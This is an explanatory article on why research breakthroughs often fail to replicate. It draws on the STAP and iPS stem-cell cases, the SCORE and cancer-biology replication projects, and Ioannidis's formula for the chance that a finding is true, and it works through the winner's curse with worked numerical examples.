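# Why most research breakthroughs fail to replicate or last, and what the few that do are worth

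## What can go wrong between an announced breakthrough and lasting benefit

Many results that scientists present as breakthroughs later turn out to be wrong, smaller than first reported, or useless outside the setting that produced them. Others hold up, and a few of those change medicine or industry. Researchers in statistics, the economics of innovation and metascience (the study of how research works) have tried to measure how often each outcome occurs and explain why. Their findings matter most to people who must act early, such as a funder choosing between projects or a forecaster estimating how fast a field will move.

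A breakthrough claim is a result published or announced as a large advance before anyone knows whether it will hold up. The definition leaves the outcome open because claims that hold up and claims that fail can look much alike on the day they are announced, as two did in stem-cell research.

### Two ways of making a stem cell

In January 2014 *Nature* published two papers by Haruko Obokata of Japan's Riken institute and her co-authors. They reported that a brief stress, such as mild acid, turned ordinary mouse cells into pluripotent stem cells, which can develop into any tissue of the body. They called the method STAP. Other laboratories could not repeat it, investigators found Obokata guilty of misconduct, and within about five months all the co-authors had agreed to retract both papers (Scientific American). Seven laboratories later ran 133 experiments to make STAP cells, and all failed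 (*Seven labs worldwide confirm STAP cells cannot be reproduced*, The Japan Times, 2015).

An older method has fared better. In 2006, Takahashi and Yamanaka made mouse cells pluripotent by adding four proteins that control which genes are active. A year later, they and other groups did the same with human cells, according to the review *Stem Cells in Cardiovascular Medicine*. Yamanaka shared the 2012 Nobel Prize for the discovery. No country approved medicines made from these induced pluripotent stem (iPS) cells until March 2026, when Japan conditionally allowed a sheet of heart muscle cells and a nerve-cell therapy for Parkinson's disease, as Jiji Press reported in *Japan OKs World's 1st iPS Cell Treatments* (2026).

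The evidence behind those medicines is thin. In the Parkinson's trial, seven patients received implants and four improved (NDTV, *First Patient Undergoes Pioneering Stem-Cell Treatment For Parkinson's*). The maker reportedly has seven years to confirm that the therapy is safe and works. In *Japan panel OK's 2 iPS cell therapies despite little data* (2026), a stem-cell commentator called the regulators' panel premature in backing the two products. The discovery has lasted, but twenty years on its worth to patients remains largely unmeasured. STAP had seemed the more attractive of the two methods because an acid bath is simpler than adding four proteins.

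### Five questions to ask of a breakthrough claim

STAP failed at the start. The iPS method passed its early tests within a year and then needed two decades to reach its first approved patients. A claim can stop anywhere along that path, and five questions cover the places where it might:

1. Is the finding real?
2. Is it as large as reported?
3. Does it transfer to new settings?
4. Do people adopt it and keep using it?
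5. How much is it worth if it passes?

Researchers can check a finding in several ways, and they have used the names for these checks loosely. The Center for Open Science, an American non-profit that coordinates large replication projects, defined them more precisely in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025). A reproduction repeats the same analysis on the same data. For example, one economist runs another's code on the other's survey file to see whether it produces the same table. A robustness check keeps the data but varies the analysis in ways that a competent colleague might defend. A replication tests the same claim with new data, so the economist would have to survey new people. A study can pass a reproduction and fail a replication, for instance if the calculations were right but the people in the sample were unusual.

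While the seven laboratories ran new experiments to test STAP, Peter Park's group at Harvard reanalysed the original team's genomic data. According to Harvard Medical School, the files were incomplete and badly labelled, but the group found serious problems less than a month after gathering enough of them. Park thought reviewers with the right training could have discredited the claim much earlier using data the original team already had. That is a reason to check whatever data a team has shared before paying for a new experiment.

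An effect can be real but much smaller than first reported. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 12 points in one trial and by 3 in later trials. The drug works, but few doctors would change a prescription for it. Results that get attention for being large tend to be overestimates.

Transfer means that a result still holds in a new setting, such as another population, another laboratory's equipment, or ordinary use instead of a controlled trial. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) uses the word generalizability for nearly the same idea. The result transferred quickly from mouse cells to human cells. Transfer from a culture dish to a patient's brain is harder, and seven patients are too few to establish it.

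Adoption depends on many things besides truth, including price, convenience and whether something better comes along. A surgical technique could work in every hospital that tries it and still disappear because it takes twice as long as the operation that surgeons already know.

Unlike the other four questions, the question of worth does not have a pass-or-fail answer. In many fields, worth may follow a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few very large values make up much of the total. For example, if nine patents are worth $10,000 each and a tenth is worth $10 million, the tenth accounts for 99% of the total value, and the average, about $1 million, is far from the value of any of them. Human height is not heavy-tailed, so the tallest of ten adults contributes only a little more than a tenth of their combined height.

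### Where the first estimate comes from

A careful judge of a new claim first asks how similar claims have fared. Those past cases are the reference class, and the share with a given outcome is the base rate. The choice of class can matter more than anything in the announcement. Among the replication projects that the National Academies compiled, a team at the drug company Amgen confirmed 11% of 53 "landmark" preclinical cancer studies, while 87% of attempts to replicate links between personality traits and life outcomes succeeded. The projects used different standards of success and did not choose studies at random, so the two figures are only roughly comparable. Still, the gap is wide enough that "most breakthroughs fail" could be true in one field but not in another, even before considering transfer or adoption.

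People often forget the base rate once they have a vivid case in front of them. The statistics lecture *Common mistakes in conditional logic* calls this the base rate fallacy, and gives the rule that corrects it:

Pr(A | B) = Pr(B | A) × Pr(A) / Pr(B)

The bar means "given". Let A be "the claim leads to lasting use" and B be "the claim appeared in a leading journal". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 claims in 1,000 lead to lasting use, and that leading journals published 80% of those and 40% of the other 910. Leading journals then published 436 claims, of which 72 led to lasting use. Knowing that a claim appeared in a leading journal raises its chance of lasting use from 9% to about 17%, but most such claims still don't lead to lasting use.

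### How moderate losses add up

The 9% in that example could result even if no single stage had very low odds of success. The probabilities below are also invented, and each applies only to the claims that reached that stage.

| Stage | Chance of passing (invented) | Claims left out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The finding is real | 60% | 600 |
| The true effect is large enough to matter | 60% | 360 |
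| The result transfers | 50% | 180 |
| People adopt it and keep using it | 50% | 90 |

In symbols, the chance of lasting use is

P(real) × P(large | real) × P(transfers | real, large) × P(kept | real, large, transfers)

or 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.09. No stage does worse than a coin toss, yet 910 claims in 1,000 drop out. The estimate should move as evidence arrives. A claim that has already proved real and large has only two stages left, and its chance is 25%.

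It is easy to ignore the conditions after the bars and multiply pass rates measured across all claims, as if the stages were independent, but the result can be badly wrong. Suppose half of all claims come from careful work and have a 90% chance of passing any given stage, while the other half are flimsy and have a 20% chance. Across all claims, every stage has a pass rate of 55%, and multiplying four such rates gives about 9%. The correct figure is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.2⁴, which is about 33%. The simple product is too low because the first stage removes most of the flimsy claims. Careful work makes up 82% of the claims that remain, so the pass rate at the next stage rises to 77%.

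The dependence can also be negative, so that claims that replicate are less likely to transfer. A laboratory might tune its conditions so finely that its effects nearly always reappear under those conditions but seldom anywhere else. If half of all claims have a 90% chance of replicating and a 20% chance of transferring, and the other half have the reverse, then each stage again has an overall pass rate of 55%. Only 18% of claims pass both stages, compared with 30% if the stages were independent.

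*Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, a preprint that compares several checks on a broad sample of published claims, found correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between the three pairs of repeatability measures, so passing one check may be a poor guide to passing another. Education had the highest estimated replication rate of any discipline and the lowest reproduction rate, and economics came close to the reverse, though the margins of error are wide. The researchers warn that one of the three correlations is probably off, because whether they tested a claim for robustness depended partly on whether it had already passed a reproduction. All of these checks concern whether a finding is real, so they cannot show how reality, transfer and adoption depend on one another.

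Two further mistakes make the product too low. One is treating a stage as required when a claim can succeed without it. Some of the 180 claims in the table that fail to transfer may still be useful in the setting where they began. If a tenth are, 18 more claims succeed and the total rises from 90 to 108. The other mistake is splitting the path into many small steps and giving each too low a probability. A forecaster who uses ten steps and gives none more than 80% cannot reach a final figure above 11%, however strong the evidence.

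### Three claims that people tend to run together

The argument that a few breakthroughs make up for the many that fail, but only for a time, contains three claims: most promising results fail, a few successes produce most of the benefit, and the returns on those few diminish. Diminishing returns means that each further unit of research effort yields less progress than the one before. If a team's first year of work raises the output of a solar cell by 8 units, its second by 4 and its third by 2, returns are diminishing, but the cell is still improving and the third year may still have been worth the money.

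A field can have a low replication rate, a few results that hold most of the value, or rising effort per result without having the other two. Nine in ten claims might fail in a field where the surviving ones are all worth about the same. In another field, every claim might hold up while one in a thousand is worth more than all the others combined. A third field might produce sound results of equal value, each taking twice the work of the last. A low replication rate is therefore not evidence that a few results hold most of the value, and neither shows that a field is running out of ideas.

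The practical advice also differs. Frequent failure is a reason to check a result before building on it. A heavy tail is a reason to back many projects, because a funder who backs only a few will probably miss the one that matters. Diminishing returns are a reason to move some effort to younger fields, or at least to expect later gains to cost more. Research can still be a good investment when most claims fail. If a funder pays one unit for each of the 1,000 claims in the table and 90 last, the funder breaks even if those 90 are worth about 11 units each on average. In a heavy-tailed field, one or two of the 90 may account for most of their total value.

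Failing to replicate is different from being proved false. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, replicated about half of the papers they tested. They list several reasons why a sound finding might not replicate: the new study may be poorly designed, miss a true effect by chance, or differ from the original in a way nobody thought important.

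Chance alone can make many true claims fail to replicate. In another invented example, 600 of 1,000 claims are true, and replications detect a true effect 80% of the time and wrongly "confirm" a false one 5% of the time. Then 480 true claims and 20 false ones replicate, so the replication rate is 50% even though 60% of the claims are true. Of the 500 claims that fail, 120, or nearly a quarter, are true. Larger replications would shrink that share.

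A successful replication does not prove a result, because the repeat study can share the original's flaw, as the National Academies point out. In the STAP case, the original team took a green glow as a sign that a gene typical of pluripotent cells was active. When Alejandro De Los Angeles repeated the procedure at Harvard, he noticed that cells can glow under a laser on their own, and with the right filters he found no sign of the active gene. A laboratory without those filters could have reported a successful replication. The case against STAP became so strong because, in addition to 133 failed experiments, researchers identified some of the original cells. In one critical experiment, those cells were a mixture of embryonic and placental stem cells that the laboratory already had.

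## How often promising findings hold up when tested again

When researchers repeat published studies in the social and behavioural sciences, about half of the findings hold up. The share is somewhat lower in laboratory cancer research and higher among famous clinical studies. Forecasters who use these rates need to know which findings the researchers chose to repeat and what they counted as success, because both choices affect the rate.

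### The SCORE replications

The broadest evidence comes from SCORE, a programme on the credibility of social and behavioural research that began in 2019 with money from DARPA, the US defence research agency. Tyner and colleagues describe its replications in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*. They drew a random sample of 3,900 papers, balanced across 62 journals and the years 2009 to 2018, and made 1,500 of them eligible for replication. Each eligible paper had to report a positive result supported by a statistical test.

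After that, the selection was no longer random, because a paper went forward only if a team with the right skills and resources took it on. Teams finished replications of 164 papers. Psychology made up a quarter of the eligible papers but more than a third of those replicated. Cheap studies were presumably overrepresented too, and nobody knows whether they replicate more or less often than expensive ones.

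Before starting, each team wrote a plan, put it through peer review (with an original author among the reviewers if one agreed) and registered it. The samples were large, and the median replication had 99.6% statistical power, meaning a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as big as the original if one existed.

By the usual test, a replication succeeded if it found a statistically significant effect with the same pattern as the original. "Significant" means that chance alone would produce so strong a result less than 5% of the time. Of 274 claims, 151 (55%) succeeded. Some papers supplied several claims, and when each paper was counted once, the rate was 49%, with an uncertainty range of 44% to 55%. In 40% of papers the replication found no significant effect, and in about 10% it found a significant effect with the opposite pattern.

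The effects also shrank. Tyner and colleagues converted most results to correlations, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so for a typical finding that share fell from about 6% to 1%. Part of the drop is a statistical consequence of replicating only positive results.

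The 99.6% power figure holds only if the original effect size was right. A study with 545 participants, the median for these replications, has only about a 65% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.10. So some of the failed replications probably missed effects that are real but small.

### Thirteen definitions of success

Tyner and colleagues compared the usual test with twelve other definitions of success, and the replication rates ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The lowest rate comes from requiring the original estimate to lie inside the replication's 95% confidence interval, the range of values that the new data leave plausible. This definition ignores error in the original estimate, and it can count a replication as a failure even if the effect is stronger than before. The highest rate comes from pooling the two studies and testing whether the combined result is significant. Because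 the original results were all positive, including them makes a significant result more likely.

The same replication can succeed by one definition and fail by another. Suppose an original study of 97 people finds a correlation of 0.25, and a replication with 556 people finds 0.10. The replication is significant, so the claim passes the usual test. But the replication's confidence interval runs from 0.02 to 0.18, which excludes 0.25, so the claim fails the strictest test. The original study, however, was too small to estimate the correlation precisely. Its own interval runs from 0.05 to 0.43, which includes 0.10, and a formal test finds no significant difference between the two results.

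Those sample sizes are realistic for SCORE. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) calculated how often each definition of success would give the right answer if the true effects were known and the samples were like SCORE's. When the true correlation was 0.1, the usual test needed a replication with more than 2,000 people to work well. Tests that compare the two effect sizes also need a large original study, and even a huge replication cannot make up for a small original. The median original study had 218 participants. One original study and one replication therefore often provide too little information to judge whether a finding replicated, even though SCORE's replications were large for the field.

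van Aert and colleagues then asked a question that the data could answer better: taking both studies together, is there an effect at all? They could compare 225 of the 274 pairs in this way. Depending on the method, they rejected "no effect" in 59% to 81% of pairs. (One more test, which their calculations showed to be too cautious, gave 56%.) The 81% comes from simple pooling, the same method that gave SCORE its highest success rate. It takes the original estimate at face value, and in the worst case they examined, it announced an effect 73% of the time when none existed. The method they judged best overall allows for the fact that the original result had to be significant to enter the sample. It rejected "no effect" in 73% of pairs.

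That 73% is not a better estimate of the replication rate, because it includes evidence from the original study and the correction doesn't cover every way researchers can push an analysis toward a positive result. But it does show that well over half of the claims could have some truth in them even if only half replicate. In a further analysis, van Aert and colleagues found clear support for a zero effect in 21% of pairs and for a small, medium or large effect in 56%. The remaining 23% were inconclusive.

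### Same data, different answers

Some claims don't hold up even when researchers reanalyze the original data. In another part of SCORE, at least five independent analysts tested the original question for each of 100 papers, using the same data and whatever method they thought best. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) reports that only 34% of the reanalyses came very close to the original effect size, rising to 57% when the tolerance was four times as wide. The analysts' conclusions varied less than their effect sizes, with 74% matching the original conclusion, 24% finding no effect or an unclear one, and 2% finding the opposite effect.

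*In social science research, the same data often leads to different conclusions*, a summary from the Catalan university UOC, whose researcher took part, attributes the spread to choices between equally valid procedures, such as how to clean the data or define a variable. The analysts' skill doesn't seem to explain it. A reader of the original paper sees only one of those choices. If a quarter of competent colleagues would have drawn a different conclusion from the same numbers, a forecaster should not treat the published analysis as the only one the data allow.

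Reproducing a paper's results from its own data ought to be the easiest check to pass. The SCORE teams could get the data for only 24% of 600 papers. According to the Center for Open Science, 74% of the 143 papers the teams tested reproduced at least approximately and 54% precisely, rising to 91% and 77% when the original authors had shared both data and code.

Newer papers share more of their data, but their results still can't always be reproduced. The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of published research, had teams examine 64 articles that the journal *Psychological Science* published in 2024 and 2025. In *What We Learned from Trying to Reproduce Psychological Science*, Brodeur, Abdul Baki and Fazio (2026) report that 58% were fully reproducible from the final dataset but only 28% from the raw data. Much of the difficulty lay in the steps between the two, such as excluding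 participants and constructing variables. Teams found at least one coding or reporting error in about 63% of the articles. Most errors were minor, but about a quarter of all the articles had at least one that could have affected the estimates or their interpretation.

Three quarters of the reports covered an article with a preregistered study, meaning the researchers had recorded their plan in advance to limit their freedom to adjust it later. Brodeur and colleagues found that in 42 of these 50 articles the researchers departed from their plan, and in 17 of the 42 they disclosed none of the departures. Preregistration is still useful because it lets outsiders compare the plan with the paper, but the word "preregistered" in an abstract is, by itself, weak evidence that the researchers followed their plan.

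### Laboratory biology

Preclinical research, which tests ideas in cells and animals before trials in patients, has produced lower replication rates. The most open evidence comes from the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology. Its organisers planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 high-impact papers published between 2010 and 2012, and finished 50 experiments from 23 papers. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, explain why so many were not finished. For instance, the data needed to calculate effect sizes and plan a sample were publicly available for only 4 of the 193. The finished experiments may not be typical of the rest.

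*Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports the results of repeating 50 experiments. One experiment could test several effects, such as whether a treatment shrank tumours and whether it prolonged survival. Of 97 positive effects with numerical results, 43% were significant in the same direction when tested again. The team would have expected about 87% if the original experiments had been right about the effects. The median effect was 85% smaller than in the original experiments, and 92% of effects were smaller.

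Errington and colleagues counted a replication as successful if it met at least three of five criteria. By that standard, 80% of null results (findings of no effect) replicated, compared with 40% of positive results. There were only 15 null results, so the 80% is a rough estimate. The 40% rate is more relevant to breakthrough claims, which are nearly always positive.

Drug companies had reported even worse results earlier. Amgen's scientists confirmed only 11% of the "landmark" studies they tested, which they had deliberately picked because they described something completely new. *Believe it or not* (Prinz, Schlange and Asadullah, 2011) reviewed 67 in-house projects at Bayer, mostly on cancer drugs, by sending a questionnaire to the scientists involved. Marginal Revolution's *How good is published academic research?* (2011) quotes a news report that Bayer's own data did not match the literature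 in 65% of the projects, which led the company to drop them. Errington and colleagues put Bayer's success rate at 25%, which leaves about a tenth of the projects in between.

Neither company disclosed much about which studies had failed or how its scientists had tested them, because the information was commercially sensitive. Outsiders therefore can't check the work or find out why a result didn't hold. According to Prinz and colleagues, some Bayer teams copied the published model exactly, but others used different cell lines or tried the idea on another disease. Some of Bayer's failures may therefore show only that a finding didn't carry over to different conditions. The company figures are good evidence that drug developers often cannot use published findings, but weaker evidence that those findings were false.

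The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, which reported in 2025, tested biomedical research from Brazil without concentrating on famous papers. More than 50 laboratories repeated dozens of experiments, each using one of three common methods. Between 15% and 45% of the experiments replicated, depending on which of five criteria the organisers applied. Low replication rates in biology are evidently not limited to papers in high-profile journals or findings that drug companies check when looking for new targets.

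Smaller projects on particular diseases had similar results. Errington and colleagues surveyed earlier work and reported that only 2 of 12 replications of spinal cord injury research clearly confirmed the original findings. The ALS Therapy Development Institute tested more than 100 potential drugs for the nerve disease ALS in mice and found that none worked, although earlier mouse research had reported benefits. Eight of those drugs had also failed in clinical trials involving thousands of patients.

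### Highly cited clinical studies

Research on patients has a better record, at least among the most cited studies. *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research* (Ioannidis, 2005) examined 49 studies of treatments or preventive measures, published in leading medical journals between 1990 and 2003 and cited more than 1,000 times each. It compared each one with later studies that were similar in size, larger, or better controlled.

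"Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research" (2005) examined 49 studies, 45 of which had claimed that a treatment worked. Later research contradicted 7 of these claims. In 7 more, the benefit turned out to be half the reported size or less, short-lived, or limited to certain settings. Another 20 held up, and nobody had adequately tested the remaining 11. The abstract reports that 44% held up, but that percentage counts the untested claims in the total. Of the 34 adequately tested claims, 59% held up and 21% were contradicted.

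Findings held up better when they came from randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance so that the groups start out alike. Among the highly cited claims, 9 of 39 randomised trials were later contradicted or weakened, compared with 5 of 6 studies without randomisation. Because the second group is so small, its result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to nearly 100%. But there is a known reason why studies without randomisation can mislead, which is that their groups may differ from the start. In 1991 a study that followed 48,470 nurses suggested that hormone therapy after menopause protected against heart disease, but the women who chose hormones may have been healthier to begin with. Later randomised trials found no such protection, and the largest found an increased risk.

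The randomised trials that later research contradicted or weakened were also smaller than the others. Ioannidis then matched each highly cited study with a less-cited one of the same type of design from the same journal and year. Among the less-cited studies, 20 positive claims held up, 8 turned out to be overstated and 2 were contradicted. These results did not differ significantly from those for the highly cited studies.

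### When the replication may be at fault

Scientists whose findings fail to replicate often reply that the replicators changed something important or made a mistake. Sometimes they are surely right, since no study can be repeated exactly. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 American study of political behaviour that used President Obama in its materials. A team repeating it today could use Obama again, the current president, or the leader of the participants' own country. Each choice rests on a guess, which may be wrong, about why the effect occurred.

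Such disputes can stay open for a long time. The New York Times (2026) reports that the archaeologists who discovered a hunting camp at Monte Verde, Chile, in 1976 dated it to about 14,500 years ago. Almost 50 years later, an independent team dated it to between 4,200 and 8,200 years ago. The original researchers dispute the new date, which isn't necessarily right just because it is more recent.

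Some evidence suggests that, at least in cancer biology, only a limited share of failed replications were near misses, in which a real effect fell just short of statistical significance. If replicators had often missed real effects this way, many of their results would have clustered just short of that threshold. Errington and colleagues found no such cluster. The results of the failed replications were spread about as evenly as one would expect if there were no real effects. Some replications could still have failed because of a botched experiment or an altered condition, either of which could eliminate an effect completely.

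Some replication teams in SCORE ran no experiments and instead used existing datasets that the original researchers had not used. Their replications succeeded 51% of the time, against 48% for teams that collected new data, so errors in running experiments are unlikely to be the main reason for failure. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups tested different kinds of study. Effects also shrank much less in the existing data, where the median correlation fell from 0.13 to 0.10, than in the new data, where it fell from 0.28 to 0.11.

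A forecaster can accept that a particular replication failed because its conditions differed from the original study's and still lower the estimate of how useful the finding will be. An effect that disappears when a competent team changes the cell line or the country may be real, but it will probably be unreliable in ordinary use, where conditions vary more than they do between two laboratories. The original authors then need to state which conditions matter, and someone needs to test that narrower claim. An explanation offered only after the replication failed deserves less weight than a condition named in the original paper.

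Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, compare preclinical cancer research to a diagnostic machine that picks ideas for clinical trials. The replication results suggest that it advances many unreliable ideas. Judging the machine fully also requires knowing how often it discards ideas that would have worked, which replications of published positive results can't show.

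### Choosing a reference class

These projects give a forecaster several possible starting points.

| Findings tested | How researchers chose them | Test of success | Share that held up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social and behavioural papers (Tyner and colleagues) | Random sample, then whichever papers teams could take on | Significant, with the same pattern | 49% of 164 papers |
| Positive effects in cancer biology (Errington and colleagues) | High-impact papers, then whichever experiments teams could finish | Significant, in the same direction | 43% of 97 effects |
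| Amgen's "landmark" cancer studies | Novel results relevant to the company | Not disclosed in detail | 11% of 53 studies |
| Bayer's drug-target projects (Prinz and colleagues) | The company's own projects | Scientists' answers to a questionnaire | About 25% of 67 projects |
| Brazilian laboratory experiments | Three common methods | Five different criteria | 15% to 45% |
| Highly cited claims that a treatment works (Ioannidis) | More than 1,000 citations | Later research agreed and did not greatly weaken the claim | 59% of the 34 tested |

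A study's design is usually the best guide to which past findings to compare it with. If a large randomised trial supports a new treatment, the relevant comparison is other randomised trials, most of which held up in Ioannidis's sample. If the evidence comes from mice, the cancer biology rate is a closer match, even if the disease and the journal are the same. None of the projects in the table covers mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, or new methods for training AI models.

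Differences between neighbouring fields are harder to use. In SCORE, 63% of education papers replicated and only 42.5% of economics papers, but the samples were just 13 and 24 papers. Chance alone could easily produce differences as large as those among SCORE's six disciplines. A sensible estimate for a new education claim lies between the field's own rate and the overall rate of 49%. For example, a forecaster might give the overall rate the weight of 20 extra papers. The 20 is a judgement, and a forecaster with more doubt about the field's small sample would choose a larger number. The 13 education papers include the equivalent of 8.2 successes, so the estimate becomes (8.2 + 0.49 × 20) / (13 + 20), or about 55%.

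Villaseñor and Nax (2026), in *A meta-perspective on reproducibility and replication rates*, compared 31 replication projects in psychology and nearby fields and found no robust link between replication rates and field or journal impact. They also found no overall improvement over time, which is a reason to be cautious about assuming that a paper is more likely to replicate just because it is recent. The Center for Open Science suggests that the effects of reforms since 2018 may yet appear in later replications. Villaseñor and Nax also saw signs that replication projects may favour extreme results when they report how many confidence intervals overlap. If so, a forecaster who remembers only the most striking project will start with a misleading estimate of how often findings replicate.

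Whether "most" promising findings fail depends on the field and on what counts as failure. Most do fail in preclinical biology, where fewer than half of positive results replicated in every project described here. In the social and behavioural sciences, the usual test gives a nearly even split, but the combined evidence from the original study and its replication points to some effect in a majority of cases. For highly cited claims that a treatment works, "most" is wrong on Ioannidis's figures. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that most reported effects are too large. In SCORE, 80% of papers had a smaller effect the second time, and the share in cancer biology was even higher.

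### Predicting which findings will replicate

People who read the papers can do better than a base rate, which gives every claim in the class the same chance of replicating. SCORE collected their judgements in two ways. In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim in a structured way before giving their estimates. In Replication Markets, participants traded on whether claims would replicate. By the best-performing measure for each, the predictions were right 76% and 78% of the time, respectively, according to the Center for Open Science. Using the best measure somewhat overstates the forecasters' accuracy, but a coin toss would have been right only about half the time.

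Suppose experts are right 76% of the time, both about claims that will replicate and about those that won't. If 49% of claims replicate, as in SCORE, a claim they expect to succeed has about a 75% chance of replicating, and one they expect to fail has about a 23% chance. A funder with money for only a few replications could use such forecasts to test the claims on which experts disagree first, and leave the likely successes and failures for later.

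Automated systems did worse. DARPA had hoped for an automatic credit score for research, and three teams built systems to produce one, including a prediction market whose traders were all bots. None could consistently tell which claims would replicate. Brian Nosek, one of SCORE's leaders, told The New York Times that the systems were picking up "some kind of signal" but would need to be much more accurate to work on their own. The programme began in 2019, so these results are weak evidence of how well the language models of late 2026 would do.

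## How far to discount a reported result

To judge a single finding from a replication rate, a forecaster also needs to know how strong the finding's evidence is and how many other results the researchers could have reported instead. Two short formulas help. One gives the chance that a positive finding is true, and the other adjusts a reported effect toward a more likely size.

### The chance that a positive finding is true

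*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) treats research as a screening test. Suppose a field tests 100 true ideas and 1,000 false ones, so the prior odds that an idea is true, R, are 0.1. If the studies have a power of 0.5, 50 of the true ideas produce a significant result, and so do 50 of the false ones at the usual threshold of 0.05. A positive finding in this field therefore has a 50% chance of being true.

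For every false idea the field tests R true ones, so the general formula, with α for the threshold, is

P(true | positive) = (power × R) / (power × R + α)

and the example becomes (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05) = 0.5. Put another way, a positive result multiplies the odds by power/α, which is 10 here, and takes them from 1 to 10 up to even. A second, independent success multiplies them by 10 again. The odds are then 10 to 1, and the chance that the finding is true is about 91%.

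The 91% holds only if the second team would also have reported a failure. Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007), in *Most Published Research Findings Are False*, extended the formula to several studies of the same question, where the result depends on how many teams tried as well as how many succeeded. If ten teams test an idea and a reader learns only that at least two succeeded, the chance that the idea is true is about 53% in this example. If the reader then learns that the other eight failed, it drops to about 6%.

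Ioannidis also added a term for bias, u. It is the share of analyses that should have come out negative but that researchers report as positive anyway, for instance because they dropped some patients or redefined the disease after seeing the data. Bias turns some misses into hits for true ideas and false ones alike:

P(true | positive) = R × [power + u(1 − power)] / (R × [power + u(1 − power)] + α + u(1 − α))

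With bias (u) at 10%, the chance that the result in the example is true falls from 50% to 27.5%. A successful unbiased replication would raise it to 79%, but one with the same bias would raise it only to 59%.

### The dispute over "most findings are false"

Ioannidis put plausible values into the formula to estimate how likely a positive result is to be true in several kinds of research. The estimate was 85% for a large, well-run randomised trial of a treatment with an even chance of working, 23% for a small early trial, 20% for a large exploratory study of disease risks, and around 0.1% for a search through thousands of genes. He concluded that most findings are false in most research designs and fields.

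Goodman and Greenland (2007), in *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False: Problems in the Analysis*, agreed that more claims are false than many people suspect, but called the proof partly circular. The only designs whose findings came out more than 50% likely to be true were those to which Ioannidis had assigned a prior probability of 50% or more. They also objected that his calculation treats a very strong result the same as one that barely passes the significance threshold, and that even a little bias removes most of a study's value as evidence. The algebra supports the point about bias, since if bias (u) is 10%, no study, however large, can raise the odds that a claim is true more than tenfold.

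In his *Author's Reply to Goodman and Greenland* (2007), Ioannidis answered that the formula accepts any significance threshold, and that findings from most small or non-randomised studies are probably less than 50% likely to be true even without bias. He considered the ceiling useful because it means researchers must get bias below the prior odds before any finding can pass 50%. The ceiling is too harsh on very strong results if the bias comes from adjusting the analysis, because adjustments can push a result past the 0.05 threshold much more easily than they can produce overwhelming evidence from noise. It is fairer to large observational studies, where a hidden difference between the groups can produce overwhelming evidence for a false claim.

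They also disagreed about whether findings in "hot" fields, where many teams compete, are less likely to be true. Each side was right about a different quantity. With the values used above, half of all positive results are true however many teams test each idea. But with ten teams per idea, an idea with at least one positive result has only a 20% chance of being true, because false ideas get ten chances to produce a positive result by luck. The 20% figure applies to a reader who hears only about the one success.

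Other critics pointed out that real effects come in all sizes, while the formula sorts ideas into true and false. In *Are most published research findings false in a continuous universe?*, Neves, Tan and Amaral (2022) simulated research with a continuous range of effects and counted an effect as true if it was big enough to matter. The results changed little. The chance that a positive result from the large trial was true fell from 85% to between 76% and 84%, depending on the mix of effects, and most of the other designs stayed below 50%. But the simulation kept Ioannidis's assumptions about power, bias and prior odds, which produce the conclusion, and nobody has measured bias or prior odds across science as a whole. The formula's arithmetic is sound, but replication rates are better evidence of how many findings fail.

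### The winner's curse

Every estimate contains some random error, and its standard error is the typical size of that error. Suppose a treatment's true effect equals one standard error. An estimate must be at least about two standard errors from zero to be significant, so a study has only a 17% chance of finding a significant effect. Any significant estimate must therefore be at least about twice the true effect, and the average one is about 2.5 times the true effect. Results picked for being large tend to overstate the truth in this way, which is known as the winner's curse.

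Van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that significant results exaggerate effects more as power falls. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a case with 6% power, worked out by the statisticians Gelman and Carlin, in which significant results overstated the effect by a factor of 9.7 on average and 24% of them pointed in the wrong direction.

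The guide also describes how an inflated first result can make the next study too small. A small trial reports a hazard ratio of 0.65, meaning that treated patients suffer the bad outcome at 65% of the usual rate. The planners of the next trial calculate that 500 patients will be enough. But the true ratio is 0.92, and because the required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the ratio's logarithm, they need roughly 27 times as many. The second trial finds no significant effect, and people conclude that the first result failed to replicate.

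Stopping a trial early can exaggerate the reported benefit, as can choosing which studies to publish. Researchers sometimes look at a trial's data partway through and end it if the benefit already looks large. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit* explains that this tends to stop a trial at a random high, so its estimate is likely to be too favourable.

### The best of 150 worthless methods

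The winner's curse gets worse as the number of candidates rises. Suppose a team tries 150 methods, none of which has any effect, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error. If Φ(x) is the chance that a given estimate falls below x standard errors, the chance that all 150 do is Φ(x)¹⁵⁰. This equals one half when Φ(x) is 0.9954, which makes x 2.60. The best method will therefore appear to be more than 2.6 standard errors above zero half the time, and its average estimate will be about 2.65 standard errors.

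A reader who saw only the best of the 150 methods would think its result clearly significant, since a single worthless method would do that well by chance less than once in 200 tries. To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 150 at 5%, the team should require a gain of about 3.4 standard errors. It could also retest the best method on new data, where a worthless method will on average show no gain.

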